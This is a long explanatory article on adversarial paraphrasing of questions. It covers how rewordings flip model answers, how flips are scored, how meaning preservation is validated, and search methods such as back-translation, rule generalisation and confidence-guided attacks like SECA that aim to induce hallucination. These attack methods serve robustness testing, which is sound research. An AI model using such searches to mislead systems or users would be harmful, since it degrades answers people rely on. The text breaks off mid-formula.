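# Adversarial paraphrasing in question answering, and how it relates to prompt perturbations and jailbreaks

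## What is an adversarial paraphrase, and what does it test?

An adversarial paraphrase rewords a question without changing its meaning, but turns a model's correct answer into a wrong one. Researchers use these paraphrases to test whether a system that answers a question correctly would still do so if someone phrased it differently. *Improving the Robustness of Question Answering Systems to Question Paraphrasing* (Gan and Ng, 2019) gives an example based on a passage that mentions commentators debating a target at a time when growth in subscriber numbers elsewhere in Europe had flattened. The model correctly answered "flattened" to the question "What was happening to subscriber numbers in other areas of Europe?" When Gan and Ng changed only "What was happening to" to "What was going on with", the model answered "growth".

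Both words come from the same clause of the passage, but they are nearly opposite answers. In a second example from the same figure, an even smaller rewording, from "associated with" to "related to", changed the answer from "Second law of thermodynamics" to "nonconservative forces". A change from a correct to an incorrect answer after a rewording is a flip. Missing information cannot explain the error, because the passage still contained the answer and the model had given it before the rewording.

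### Forms of question and their scores

Experiments on rewording use three main forms of question answering, and what counts as a wrong answer differs between them.

Gan and Ng's example belongs to the oldest of these, in which the model picks its answer out of a passage. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SQuAD*, published the benchmark it comes from, a set of 107,785 questions that paid crowdworkers wrote about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The answer is always a span, meaning an unbroken stretch of the passage. Exact match is the percentage of answers that agree word for word with a reference answer, ignoring punctuation and the articles "a", "an" and "the". The other score, F1, gives partial credit for overlapping words. Precision is the share of the model's words that also occur in the reference answer, recall is the share of the reference answer's words that the model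 produced, and

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Where a question has several reference answers, the best F1 counts.

Whether a changed answer counts as a flip can depend on which of the two scores is used. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Rules for Debugging NLP Models*, contracted "What has been the result of this publicity?" to "What's been the result of this publicity?" The model's answer changed from "increased scrutiny on teacher misconduct" to "teacher misconduct". Exact match falls from 1 to 0, which makes this a flip. But every word of the short answer is in the reference, so precision is 1, recall is 2/5, and F1 is about 0.57, and a lenient reader might call it half an answer. In Rajpurkar and colleagues' test, even humans reached only 77.0% exact match, against 86.8% F1, mostly because they included or left out inessential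 words. Exact match alone will therefore count some answers as flips when they differ only in inessential words.

Multiple choice avoids the trimming problem. In *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) assembled 7,787 school science questions, usually with four options. One asks which property of a mineral a person can determine just by looking at it: luster, mass, weight or hardness. In the rewording experiments that use these questions, the model gets no passage and is scored on accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%.

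Navarro Carranza (2025), in *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests*, reworded only the questions and kept the options verbatim. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to write replies to a prompt), fell from 90% to 84% on 300 of the easier questions. A drop in accuracy is a net figure, however:

drop = share going from right to wrong − share going from wrong to right.

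A six-point drop on 300 questions is a net loss of about 18 correct answers. Navarro Carranza found that a "nontrivial minority" of the changes were from wrong answers to correct ones, so the drop understates how often rewording changed whether an answer was correct.

The remaining form is the open-ended response, such as advice or a story. No list of correct answers could cover everything acceptable, so researchers compare responses instead. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) describe a common procedure in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. The tested model and a reference model both respond to 805 instructions. For each pair of responses, a language model acting as judge estimates the probability that it prefers the tested model's response. The win-rate is the average of these probabilities, and 50% means parity with the reference model.

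Judges' preferences depend partly on the length of a response. When Dubois and colleagues told GPT-4 Turbo to be concise, its win-rate against its own ordinary responses was 22.9%; when they asked for as much detail as possible, it was 64.3%. Their correction for length narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. A rewording that draws a shorter response can therefore lower an uncorrected win-rate without introducing any errors. This kind of score also doesn't draw a sharp line between correct and incorrect, so it is safer to describe the effect of a rewording as a loss in score than as a flip.

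Some recent experiments fall between these forms. *Hallucination-R1* (Yu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used short factual questions with no passage or answer options. The model answered in free text, but a second language model still marked each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the known correct one.

### The formal test

Write f for the model, x for the original question and x′ for the rewording. Ribeiro and colleagues use a function SemEq(x, x′), which equals 1 if the two wordings are semantically equivalent and 0 if they are not. Semantic equivalence here means that both wordings ask the same thing and have the same correct answers. The rewording x′ is then an adversarial paraphrase of x for the model f when

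- SemEq(x, x′) = 1,
- f(x) is correct, and
- f(x′) is incorrect.

Ribeiro and colleagues' own formula is broader because it requires only that f(x) ≠ f(x′). It therefore also covers a wrong answer that becomes right or changes to another wrong answer. In their experiments, though, they used only examples that the model originally got right, as did Yu and colleagues.

The paraphrase must keep the original question's meaning, because otherwise the "wrong" answer may be the right answer to a new question. The original answer, f(x), must also be correct, so that the test can separate inconsistency from ignorance. A model that never learned a fact will fail under any wording, so a second failure adds little information. If the model answers the original question correctly and the paraphrase wrongly, Yu and colleagues argue, it may well have the fact but fail to produce it reliably.

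A model may answer the original question correctly by luck, so a wrong answer to the reworded version doesn't prove that it had the knowledge and lost it to the wording. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options, and guesses afresh for each wording. It will get about a quarter of the original questions right, and miss the reworded version of about three quarters of those. Each miss would look like a flip, although the model never knew the answer. Yu and colleagues grant that it is hard to establish what a model truly "knows", and they treat inconsistency between wordings as a practical signal rather than proof.

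Language models often choose their words with some randomness, so the same question asked twice can also get different answers by chance. Navarro Carranza switched this randomness off when the models answered. An experimenter who leaves it on needs to ask the original question repeatedly as well, or ordinary variation will look like an effect of the paraphrase.

### Average and worst-case performance

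One flip shows that a failure is possible. To say how steady a model is, researchers put several equivalent wordings of each question to it and then summarise the scores:

average performance = the mean over questions of the mean score across wordings;

worst-case performance = the mean over questions of the lowest score across wordings.

For answers that are simply right or wrong, worst-case performance is the share of questions that the model gets right under every wording tried. It can be much lower than average performance. If a model gets each question right under four out of five wordings, its average is 80% and its worst case is zero.

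Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, measured average and worst-case performance on open-ended requests, using the original wording and ten paraphrases of each. Llama-2-70B-chat, an older open model, had a win-rate of 32.2% on the original wordings, 29.2% on average over all eleven, and 9.4% in the worst case. The score on the original wording, which benchmarks normally report, was in this case close to the average but far above the worst case. Cao and colleagues argue for focusing on the worst case because ordinary users can't be expected to master prompt phrasing.

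That is a reasonable argument, but the typical user types one wording, not the worst of eleven, so the average better predicts that user's result. Worst-case accuracy also can only stay the same or fall as the experimenter adds wordings, and it counts every random mistake, so it means little without the number of wordings tested. In *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, Jia and Liang (2017) point out that this happens with people too. If five groups of readers see the same unchanged question, at least one group will probably get it wrong.

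Yu and colleagues tested a more recent model, GPT-5, with both one paraphrase and five, using 5,437 factual questions it had already answered correctly. A single generated paraphrase led to a wrong answer on 9.9% of the questions, and at least one of five did so on 26.0%. If every paraphrase had carried an independent 9.9% risk, at least one of five would have led to a wrong answer on about 41% of the questions. If the same questions had failed under every paraphrase, the figure would have stayed near 10%. The actual result lies between the two, which suggests that some questions are fragile, many are fairly steady, and the rest depend on wording and chance.

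*RoParQ* (2025) introduces another way to summarize the scores, a consistency measure based on the standard deviation of a model's accuracy across variants of a question. The standard deviation alone doesn't show whether a model is accurate, since a model that is always wrong has a standard deviation of zero.

### Too sensitive, or too stable

Flips under paraphrase are a case of oversensitivity, which means changing the output when the meaning of the input has not changed. For example, a model might answer "the Danube" to "Which river runs through Vienna?" but wrongly answer "the Rhine" to "What river flows through Vienna?", even though the two questions mean the same thing.

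Overstability is the reverse, where a model keeps its output even though the meaning has changed. A model that answers "Mercury" to both "Which planet is closest to the Sun?" and "Which planet is farthest from the Sun?" is overstable. Jia and Liang drew this contrast to explain their experiment, which added misleading sentences to the passage. *Adversarial Over-Sensitivity and Over-Stability Strategies for Dialogue Models* (2018) tests for the same weakness in conversation. It makes edits labelled "Should-Change", such as adding "don't" to "I want some coffee" or changing "install" to "uninstall", and checks whether the model's reply changes.

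A paraphrase test cannot detect overstability, which is a model's failure to change its answer when the meaning of a question changes. A model that answered "Mercury" to every question would never change its answer when a question was reworded, and would look perfectly stable on the few questions where "Mercury" is correct. Low sensitivity to wording is good only if the model still responds to changes of meaning.

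### Access to the model

The ways a tester can search for damaging rewordings depend on their access to the model. With black-box access, the tester can only send the model text and see what it returns. White-box access also lets the tester see the weights, which are the numbers set during training, and the gradients, which indicate how small changes to the input would shift the output. Ribeiro and colleagues used only black-box access.

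Attacks differ in how much access to the model they need. Jia and Liang describe one that needs none, another that needs a small number of queries, and a third that also needs the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, but not its gradients. Yu and colleagues trained their paraphrase generator using one small model's answers, then tested its paraphrases on other models, including GPT-5. These differences matter when comparing results, because an ordinary user could run into a failure by accident if it can be found without any access, while a long search with full access is better evidence of how badly a model can fail under deliberate attack.

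### Related terms

A prompt perturbation is any small change to a prompt that should leave the task unchanged, such as a typo, a new layout or a rewording. Adversarial paraphrases are perturbations that keep the prompt fluent. Cao and colleagues would expect some loss in performance on less fluent prompts, such as those with missing words or sentences out of order.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output that its safety training or safeguards should prevent. An adversarial paraphrase is instead meant to make the model answer a permitted question incorrectly.

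*Adversarial Paraphrasing* (Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2025) uses the term differently, to mean rewording AI-written text so that detectors classify it as human-written.

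## When do two wordings ask the same question?

A flip counts against a model only if the rewording kept the question's meaning, so someone first has to establish that SemEq(x, x′) = 1 for each pair of questions. That is a lot of work at the scale of recent experiments. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) generated 264,761 rewordings in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*.

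### How a rewording can change the answer

A change of tense can turn one question into another. "Who chairs the committee?" has one answer, but "Who has chaired the committee?" may have a dozen. Gan and Ng's paraphrase generator made a similar change when it turned a question about measures the European Court of Justice "cannot uphold" into one about measures it "has not been able to uphold". The paraphrase is about the court's record so far rather than what the court may do.

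The same generator also changed "measures" to "a number of measures", which turned a rule about all such measures into a statement about some of them. This changes the scope, which is how much of a sentence a word like "all", "some" or "not" applies to. Scope is especially easy to get wrong around negation. A country that signed two of three treaties is a correct answer to "Which countries did not sign all the treaties?" but not to "Which countries signed none of the treaties?"

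A presupposition is something a question takes for granted. "Which of these two drugs lowers blood pressure?" presupposes that one of them does, and it has no direct answer if neither does. Adding "if either" after "drugs" allows the answer "neither".

Technical terms often have only rough equivalents in everyday language. *PSF-Med* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026), which tests models that answer questions about chest X-rays, treats "Is there a pneumothorax?" and "Does this X-ray show a collapsed lung?" as identical in meaning. A pneumothorax is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall. But people also use "collapsed lung" for atelectasis, where part of the lung deflates, often with no trapped air. If an X-ray shows only atelectasis, a model could defensibly answer "no" to the first question and "yes" to the second.

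Two wordings can also require different levels of detail. A natural answer to "Where is the Louvre?" is "Paris", but "In which country is the Louvre?" requires "France". If the reference answer is still "Paris" after the question is reworded, the scorer will mark "France" as wrong.

The choice of how strictly to test equivalence is partly a matter of judgment. Sadanandan and Behzadan accept a rewording only if it would have the same yes-or-no answer as the original for every possible chest X-ray. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires only that the expected answer stay the same and that the question keep the information needed to reach it. Under this looser standard, the two committee questions are equivalent if the committee has only ever had one chair. This standard is enough for counting flips, because the same answer is correct for both wordings. It is a weaker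 basis for saying that only the wording changed, since a rewording that adds a hint would also pass.

### Similarity scores

The cheapest automatic check uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes to represent a text. Texts with similar content should get similar lists. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between the two lists u and v,

cos(u, v) = u · v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖),

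and the experimenter accepts a rewording if this exceeds a chosen threshold. (Ribeiro and colleagues instead scored equivalence by translating questions into other languages and back.)

Cosine similarity depends heavily on shared words, so it can miss a small edit that reverses the meaning. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grant funding gave a similarity of 0.96. Negating one of the two sentences gave 0.98, so the contradiction scored as the closer match.

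In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited a working check of this kind, meant to raise an alarm when a rewrite changed the meaning of an instruction. It caught none of 56 harmful changes. One changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a similarity score of 0.9608, far above the 0.60 below which the alarm would go off. No threshold could have separated the harmful changes, which scored between 0.832 and 0.9997, from the faithful rewrites, which scored between 0.869 and 0.993.

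Frias also tested nine embedding set-ups at five thresholds taken from existing software and published advice. He measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad rewrites caught and the share of good ones accepted. Guessing scores 0.5, while the median result was 0.525 and the best was 0.700. The strongest embeddings did much better at telling reversals from paraphrases when both shared the same number of words with the original, so embeddings do contain some of the information needed. But Frias's test sets were small, came from a single annotator and consisted of instructions, so his figures may not apply exactly to questions or to other data.

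Gan and Ng found similar results for questions. They kept only rewordings that scored above 0.95 on a similarity model, then paid people to rate 3,000 of them. Although that threshold seems strict, the annotators judged only 78.1% of these to be equivalent to the original.

A high average embedding similarity is weak evidence that edits preserve meaning. Romanou and colleagues cite an average of 0.962 to support their claim that their typos and other small edits did so. Frias's reversed drug instruction scored almost exactly the same, though on a different embedding model.

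### Entailment in both directions

One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "The dog is barking" entails "An animal is making a noise", but not the other way round, because the animal might be a cat. Two statements mean the same thing when each entails the other. Checking both directions catches rewordings that make a question broader or narrower, which similarity scores tend to miss.

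Questions aren't true or false, so the idea of entailment has to be adapted for them. Sadanandan and Behzadan's rule about every possible X-ray is one way to adapt it. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, gave both questions to a model trained to recognise entailment and required a score of at least 0.75 in each direction. This was the last of several steps, and their error rates are for the whole process, so they don't show how much the entailment step contributed.

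Evidence from other kinds of text is discouraging. Frias tried replacing the similarity check with an entailment model. The probability that the model would rank a random faithful rewrite above a random harmful one was 0.831 on the first set of examples, but only 0.533 on a separately written set. Guessing gives 0.5. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) reports that these models often found entailment for statements that people had labelled as wrong, for instance when the text only contained an accusation or mentioned an event that never took place.

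### A language model as judge

Recent experiments mostly use a general-purpose language model to judge whether two questions mean the same thing. Faghih and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini for this before their entailment step. Five people then checked about 1,250 pairs, and their agreement with the process ranged from 92.4% on school mathematics problems to 98.0% on questions about common misconceptions.

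Agreement figures like these can mislead, because most rewordings are fine and a judge can score well by approving nearly everything. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, found this problem in grammar tests rather than paraphrases. Each item was a pair of sentences, one of which was supposed to be more acceptable. Human judges failed to support the intended choice in 19 of 348 English pairs, so a validator that approved every pair would agree with them about 94.5% of the time. Three 2026 models, asked to pick the better sentence, agreed with the human majority on 93.7% to 95.3% of pairs but caught only 9% to 20% of the pairs that humans didn't support, while a single human judge caught 47%.

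Tang and Qu also found a bias in what the models rejected. Ten small language models scored 18.9 percentage points lower on pairs that had human support but failed the main model-based filter than on pairs that passed it. If the same holds for paraphrases, a model judge would reject some good rewordings because they confuse models. The experiment would miss real flips as well as count false ones.

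*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that language-model judges make correlated errors, so a panel of nine is worth only about two independent votes. Agreement between models therefore can't replace agreement with people. Sadanandan and Behzadan used GPT-5-mini as the judge and report that Claude Haiku 4.5 agreed with it on 458 of 500 pairs (91.6%). They did not conduct a formal human review, which they say would strengthen the validation.

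Lunardi and colleagues relied on the tested models even more directly. To argue that their rewordings kept the meaning, they point out that models gave more distinct answers as the number of rewordings grew, and that average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last rewording of each question. Neither result is conclusive, because rewordings that changed the question would also produce more distinct answers, and such rewordings could easily be as common among the first as among the last.

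### Human review

Researchers still measure the other methods against human judgment, and human checks have given very different results for different sets of rewordings. Some of the worst results come from *Benchmarking Robustness of Machine Reading Comprehension Models* (Si, Yang and colleagues, 2020), which presents AdvRACE, a benchmark built from English exams for school pupils. One planned test set reworded the passages but not the questions. Professional annotators tried to answer 50 sampled items and found 15 unanswerable, 13 because key information had gone missing and two because the text made no sense. Si and colleagues dropped that set. In the four test sets they kept, at least 98% of the sampled items were answerable.

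Newer generators usually preserve meaning better. In *Binding Paraphrased Instructions to Encountered Objects in sLLM Agents under Partial Observability* (2026), three annotators reviewed 328 reworded instructions for a simulated agent and found that 319 (97.3%) kept the original task. But graduate students who checked the output of Yu and colleagues' generator on questions about common misconceptions found that a single paraphrase kept the meaning only 83% of the time. That generator was trained to produce paraphrases that make models fail, and changing the question is an easy way to do that. The other 17% isn't directly comparable to GPT-5's 9.9% failure rate on single paraphrases, which comes from a different set of questions, but it shows that the share of invalid rewordings can be as large as the effect being studied.

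Some of this variation comes from the annotators and their instructions. Gan and Ng offered a five-point scale with a neutral option, while the agent study asked for a yes or no. The agent study's annotators came from the researchers' own group, but they finished before anyone ran the models and didn't know which verdict would favour the benchmark. Romanou and colleagues included deliberately poor paraphrases, about 5% of the total, to check that their annotators would use the bottom of the scale.

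Individual reviewers also make many mistakes. The single judge in Tang and Qu's comparison missed about half of the bad pairs, and only 16% of the pairs this judge flagged were bad according to the remaining judges. With a majority of five judges, that figure rose to 32%. Gan and Ng kept a rewording in their final test set only if both annotators agreed that it was equivalent, which left 1,062 questions after they removed duplicates. They describe no similar check for the 56 adversarial questions they wrote by hand.

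### Why the flips need their own audit

Even when few rewordings change the question, they can account for a large share of the cases where a model appears to flip its answer. Suppose 100 of an experimenter's 2,000 rewordings changed the question. A changed question usually has a different answer, so suppose 80% of those 100 appear to flip the model's answer, compared with 5% of the 1,900 that kept the meaning. Then 80 of the 175 apparent flips, or about 46%, come from changed questions.

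- Invalid flips: 100 × 0.80 = 80
- Valid flips: 1,900 × 0.05 = 95
- Invalid share of all flips: 80 / 175 ≈ 46%

Only 5% of the rewordings are invalid, but they account for nearly half of the flips, so the experimenter would report a flip rate of 8.75% when the true rate is 5%. A reviewer who checked a random sample of 200 rewordings wouldn't discover this error, because they would find about ten bad ones and correctly conclude that about 95% were valid.

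More generally, if a share p of the rewordings changed the question, and these flip the answer at rate a while valid rewordings flip it at rate b, then

invalid share of flips = pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

The share rises as b falls, so the problem gets worse as models get steadier. If the valid rewordings in the example flipped the model only 1% of the time, they would cause 19 flips and the invalid ones would cause 80, so 81% of the apparent failures would come from the experimenter's mistakes in rewording.

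Faghih and colleagues' results fit this pattern. They measured how often a model's answer to the original mathematics problem differed from its most common answer across the rewordings. When they required GPT-5 as well as GPT-4.1-mini to approve each rewording, this rate fell from 3.09% to 1.98% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.66% to 1.35% for GPT-4.1-mini. For the much weaker Llama-3 8B, it fell only from 13.68% to 13.10%. They conclude that their findings survive stricter filtering. This is true overall, but for the strongest models, a third to a half of the measured instability disappeared. Some of that drop may have other causes, since the stricter filter also reduced the average number of rewordings per problem from 8.44 to 7.30 and may have removed some difficult but valid ones.

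Rewordings that change a question's meaning also tend to be of the kinds that most often flip models' answers. Sadanandan and Behzadan's judge rejected 93.3% of the rewordings that used negation. Among the rewordings they kept, flip rates were highest, at 25% to 35%, for those that changed how the question framed presence or absence, compared with 6% to 8% for swapped synonyms. One of their examples changes "Is there X?" to "Is there any sign of X?", and a radiologist could reasonably say yes to the second while doubting the first. It is also unclear how thorough the filtering was. Their table of accepted rewordings includes 16,714 with negation. At a 93.3% rejection rate, that would have required about 250,000 candidates, more than they generated across all types.

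Worst-case performance is even more sensitive to invalid rewordings, because one is enough to spoil a question. If 5% of rewordings are invalid, independently of one another, about 23% of questions with five rewordings will have at least one that is invalid, as will about 40% of questions with ten.

The remedy is to have people review the pairs that flipped. In the example, that means reading 175 pairs instead of 2,000. The reviewers should also see some pairs that didn't flip, and they shouldn't see the model's answers, or they may look for excuses for the model. A random sample of all the rewordings is still useful for estimating how many were valid, which is the number to divide by when calculating the flip rate. Errors in scoring the answers can also create false flips, which reviewing only the questions won't find.

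### Questions that are ambiguous to begin with

Some questions have more than one correct answer even in their original wording. "Who won the US Open in 2020?" could mean Dominic Thiem or Naomi Osaka, who won the tennis singles titles, or Bryson DeChambeau, who won the golf. Suppose a model answers "Thiem" to this wording and "Osaka" to "Who was the 2020 US Open champion?" Both answers are true, and any reasonable test would treat the two wordings as equivalent because they are equally ambiguous. But if the benchmark lists only Thiem, it will mark "Osaka" wrong and record a flip.

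Sadanandan and Behzadan raise a similar problem with medical images. A model given an X-ray with an unclear shadow may respond differently to "Is there a mass?" and "Could this be a nodule?" because the image supports more than one reading. Lunardi and colleagues found that models were least consistent on the OpenBookQA and RACE benchmarks, and suggest that more complex and ambiguous questions may be part of the reason.

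Rewording can also remove an ambiguity. "Who won the men's singles at the 2020 US Open?" has the same listed answer as the original, so it would pass Romanou and colleagues' test. But it is narrower, so it would fail a two-way entailment test. A model that answered "DeChambeau" to the original and "Thiem" to this version would be correct both times.

People disagree about meaning too, and not only because they are careless. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* uses a dataset in which 100 people labelled each pair of sentences as entailment, contradiction or neither. On some pairs, the labels split almost evenly three ways. A majority vote would still give such a pair a label, but it would be odd to treat that label as a fact about what the sentences mean.

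Before testing any rewordings, researchers can show the original question to several people. If people interpret it differently, the researchers can set it aside or list more than one correct answer. The inconsistency may still matter to users. Someone who asks about the US Open and hears only about tennis can't tell that the model chose one of three readings. A better response would mention the others or ask which event the user meant. But counting this failure to deal with ambiguity as a flip would wrongly suggest that the model had given a false answer.

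## How are damaging rewordings found?

Most rewordings do no harm, even those from a generator trained to cause errors, like that of Yu and colleagues. Finding a damaging one requires trying many equivalent wordings or knowing in advance which kind is likely to work. Researchers have written rewordings by hand, tested machine-made paraphrases one by one, turned single failures into general rules, and used language models to search for damaging wordings.

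### Writing by hand

Reading-comprehension models in 2019 tended to find a part of the passage that shared many words with the question, then return a nearby phrase of the right type, such as a year. Gan and Ng wrote adversarial paraphrases to exploit this. They looked for passages containing a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one, and reworded the question using words near the wrong answer.

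One passage about the television series Doctor Who mentions that 826 instalments "have been televised since 1963", and later that the makers filmed the series for HDTV (high-definition television) starting with a special in 2009. A model correctly answered "2009" to the question "In what year did Doctor Who begin being shown in HDTV?" Gan and Ng changed the question to "Since what year has Doctor Who been televised in HDTV?", and the model answered "1963". The new question still asks about HDTV, so the correct answer is still 2009, but the words "since" and "been televised" now match the part of the passage about 1963.

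They wrote 56 questions like this. They also used the 1,062 ordinary paraphrases that their human annotators had approved, which came from a generator that never consulted the models under test. The generator took a question along with a suggested word or phrase from a database of paraphrases, and wrote a new question around the suggestion. Gan and Ng then gave both sets to BERT, a 2018 model that had outscored humans on SQuAD, and to two older systems, DrQA and BiDAF. The F1 scores were:

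| Model | Ordinary set, original | Ordinary set, reworded | Adversarial set, original | Adversarial set, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.78 | 87.63 | 89.31 | 63.18 |
| DrQA | 76.25 | 74.25 | 81.02 | 48.94 |
| BiDAF | 76.85 | 73.51 | 81.55 | 38.30 |

The ordinary paraphrases lowered each model's score by about two to three points, while the adversarial ones lowered it by 26 to 43. But 56 questions is a very small test, and each one is worth 1.8 percentage points. By exact match, BERT went from 46 correct answers to 32, and the 95% margin of error on its score after rewording is about 13 points either way. A fall of that size is hard to attribute to chance, but the gap between DrQA (22 correct) and BiDAF (17 correct) could easily be chance.

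The 56 questions aren't a random sample of SQuAD. Gan and Ng could write one only when the passage contained a competing answer near words they could reuse, so the results apply to questions of that kind, not to reading comprehension in general.

This method needs no access to the model, only a good guess about its weakness. A person has to work on every question, which is presumably why the set is so small. The method also doesn't work for questions that come without a passage, and a set built around one weakness is of little use for testing a model that no longer has it.

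### Generate and test

Ribeiro and colleagues found damaging paraphrases by trial and error, so they didn't need a theory of what would confuse the model. They took questions the model answered correctly, generated paraphrases of each, and tried them on the model until its answer changed or they ran out of acceptable paraphrases.

The candidates came from back-translation through Portuguese and French. This process can turn an English sentence x into many different English sentences, and the translation systems assign each result x′ a probability, P(x′|x). A high probability suggests that x′ is both close in meaning to x and natural English.

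These probabilities aren't comparable between questions, though. If one question has ten perfect paraphrases and another has only one, the ten have to share the probability between them, and each will look worse than the single paraphrase of the other question. Ribeiro and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the probability that the question comes back unchanged:

S(x, x′) = min(1, P(x′|x) / P(x|x)).

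If a question comes back unchanged with probability 0.02 and as a particular paraphrase with probability 0.005, that paraphrase scores 0.005/0.02, or 0.25. A paraphrase counts as equivalent if it scores at least 0.0008, so it can be up to 1,250 times less likely than the unchanged question and still pass. This low threshold best separated the pairs that paid crowdworkers had judged equivalent from the rest.

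One of their examples is a question about a photograph, "What color is the tray?", which the model correctly answered with "Pink". It answered "Green" to "What colour is the tray?", "Which color is the tray?", "What color is it?" and "How color is tray?", in descending order of score. The last isn't grammatical, so a person still has to check the search results.

The search uses only the model's final answers. It requires one query per candidate, plus training the translation systems. It was about as good as people at finding valid failures. Ribeiro and colleagues gave crowdworkers 100 questions about photographs, with three workers per question and ten attempts each, and told them immediately whether each attempt had changed the model's answer. Other workers then judged whether the rewordings kept the original meaning. The crowdworkers succeeded in 34% of cases and the automatic search in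 36%. People did better when they picked the best of the search's five top-scoring paraphrases instead of writing their own, succeeding in 45% of cases.

The search and the crowdworkers often succeeded on different questions. The search's edits changed 6.2 characters on average, while the workers' edits changed 18.1. One worker turned "Where is the blue van?" into "What is the blue van's location?" Back-translation rarely makes this kind of change because it tends to keep the sentence's structure. A model that answers correctly throughout this search may therefore still fail when someone restructures the sentence. The translation systems are also unreliable on long texts, so the method works only for single sentences.

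### Turning single failures into rules

A developer will struggle to see what several hundred flips have in common. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore generalised them into rules that replace one piece of text with another wherever the first occurs.

Suppose the model fails when "What color is it?" becomes "Which color is it?" The smallest rule that describes this change is "What → Which". A narrower rule includes the next word, "What color → Which color", and another replaces that word with its part of speech, "What NOUN → Which NOUN". The algorithm generates all three rules and applies them to the rest of the questions.

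It then keeps only the rules that preserve meaning, as measured by the score S, in at least 90% of the sentences they apply to. "What → Which" fails this test because it produces sentences such as "Which is he doing?"

Even after filtering there are too many rules for a person to read, and a lot of them expose the same failures. Let B be the number of rules that someone is willing to review, and let SEA(x, r(x)) equal 1 if rule r turns x into an equivalent question that changes the model's answer, and 0 otherwise. The aim is to choose a set R of at most B rules that maximises

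Σₓ max over r in R of S(x, r(x)) · SEA(x, r(x)).

Taking the maximum means each question counts only once, under the rule that flips it with the most faithful wording. Suppose rule A flips 70 questions, rule B flips 60, including 50 that A also flips, and rule C flips 30 that neither A nor B flips. If all the similarity scores are equal, the best pair is A and C, even though B flips twice as many questions as C.

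Finding the best set exactly is too slow when there are many rules, so the algorithm works greedily, adding whichever rule raises the total most at each step. The gain from adding a rule can only shrink as the set grows, which guarantees that the greedy method reaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible total. This guarantee applies only to the rules the algorithm has proposed, as measured by its own similarity score, so it doesn't mean that the rules cover 63% of the model's weaknesses.

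Some of the rules that came out of this are strikingly trivial. On BiDAF, contracting "What is" and similar phrases to "What's" flipped 2% of the answers that had been correct, and so did putting "So" in front of a question. Doubling the question mark flipped 3%, or 202 questions. After that change, the model gave the length of the Rhine as "more than 1,050,000" instead of 1,230 km. For the model that answered questions about photographs, the figures were:

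- "What NOUN → Which NOUN": 3.9%
- contracting "Who is", "What has" and the like: 3.3%
- "color → colour": 2.2%
- contracting "Where is" or "How is": 2.1%

Together, these four rules flipped more than 10% of the model's correct answers. The most damaging rule was probably so damaging because the model's training data contained no questions beginning with "Which".

Ribeiro and colleagues also compared the algorithm's rules with rules written by 26 people who had taken at least a graduate course in machine learning or language processing. Participants could edit examples and test rules, immediately seeing how many errors each caused, before submitting up to ten. They then reviewed 20 of the algorithm's rules and accepted those they considered equivalent in meaning. The participants' own rules flipped 3.0% of correct answers about photographs, while the algorithm's rules that they accepted flipped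 14.2%. For a second model, which classified film reviews as positive or negative, the figures were 3.3% and 10.9%. Participants took an average of 16.9 minutes to write rules for the photograph questions and 10.1 minutes to review the algorithm's.

The comparison is fair in one respect, because the same person judged the validity of both sets of rules. But the experts had only about 15 minutes, while the algorithm had already tested paraphrases of the whole dataset. With a week, the experts might have closed much of the gap.

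Like the search it builds on, the method needs only the model's answers, but it has to run that search over a whole dataset before it can propose any rules. Errors in the similarity score also lead to bad rules. Of the 20 rules for photograph questions, the experts accepted only 8.7 on average, although all 20 had passed the 90% filter. One rule they rejected changed "are" to "is", which produced "Where is the water bottles". A rule can express only a local substitution, so this method could not produce the blue van example either.

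### Using the model's confidence as a guide

Generate-and-test only records whether a rewording changed the answer. A search can be more efficient if it also measures how close each rewording came to changing the answer, because the next attempt can then start from a near miss.

Wu, Arendt and Volkova (2020), in *Evaluating Neural Machine Comprehension Model Robustness to Noisy Inputs and Adversarial Attacks*, used the model's confidence to choose which words in the passage to attack, and left the question unchanged. They deleted each word in turn and recorded how the model's answer and confidence changed. They counted a word as important if removing it lowered the model's confidence in the right answer or raised it in a wrong one. A paraphrasing system then rewrote the passage without the five most important words, a method they called strategic paraphrasing. On 1,000 SQuAD examples, this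 lowered F1 from 89.96 to 84.55, whereas ordinary paraphrasing made little difference.

Banning the important words is risky because the answer may depend on them. In Wu and colleagues' own example, the question is "Who led the Broncos with 105 receptions?" and the original passage gives that figure for Demaryius Thomas. The paraphrase says that Thomas "was leading a team of 1,304 yards" and leaves out the 105 receptions. The model switched to another player, but the passage no longer contained the fact needed to answer the question. Some of the 5.4-point loss must come from cases like this.

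### Search with language models

A language model can propose much freer rewordings than a translation system. In *SECA* ("semantically equivalent and coherent attacks"), Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) combined such rewordings with a search guided by confidence. They wanted to make models hallucinate, meaning produce false or unsupported statements, in response to questions that a real user might ask. One of their examples rewrites "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" as "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

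They used multiple-choice questions and picked a target for each one, the wrong option w that the model considered most likely. SECA then looks for the rewording x′ that

maximises log P(w | x′), subject to SemEq(x, x′) = 1,

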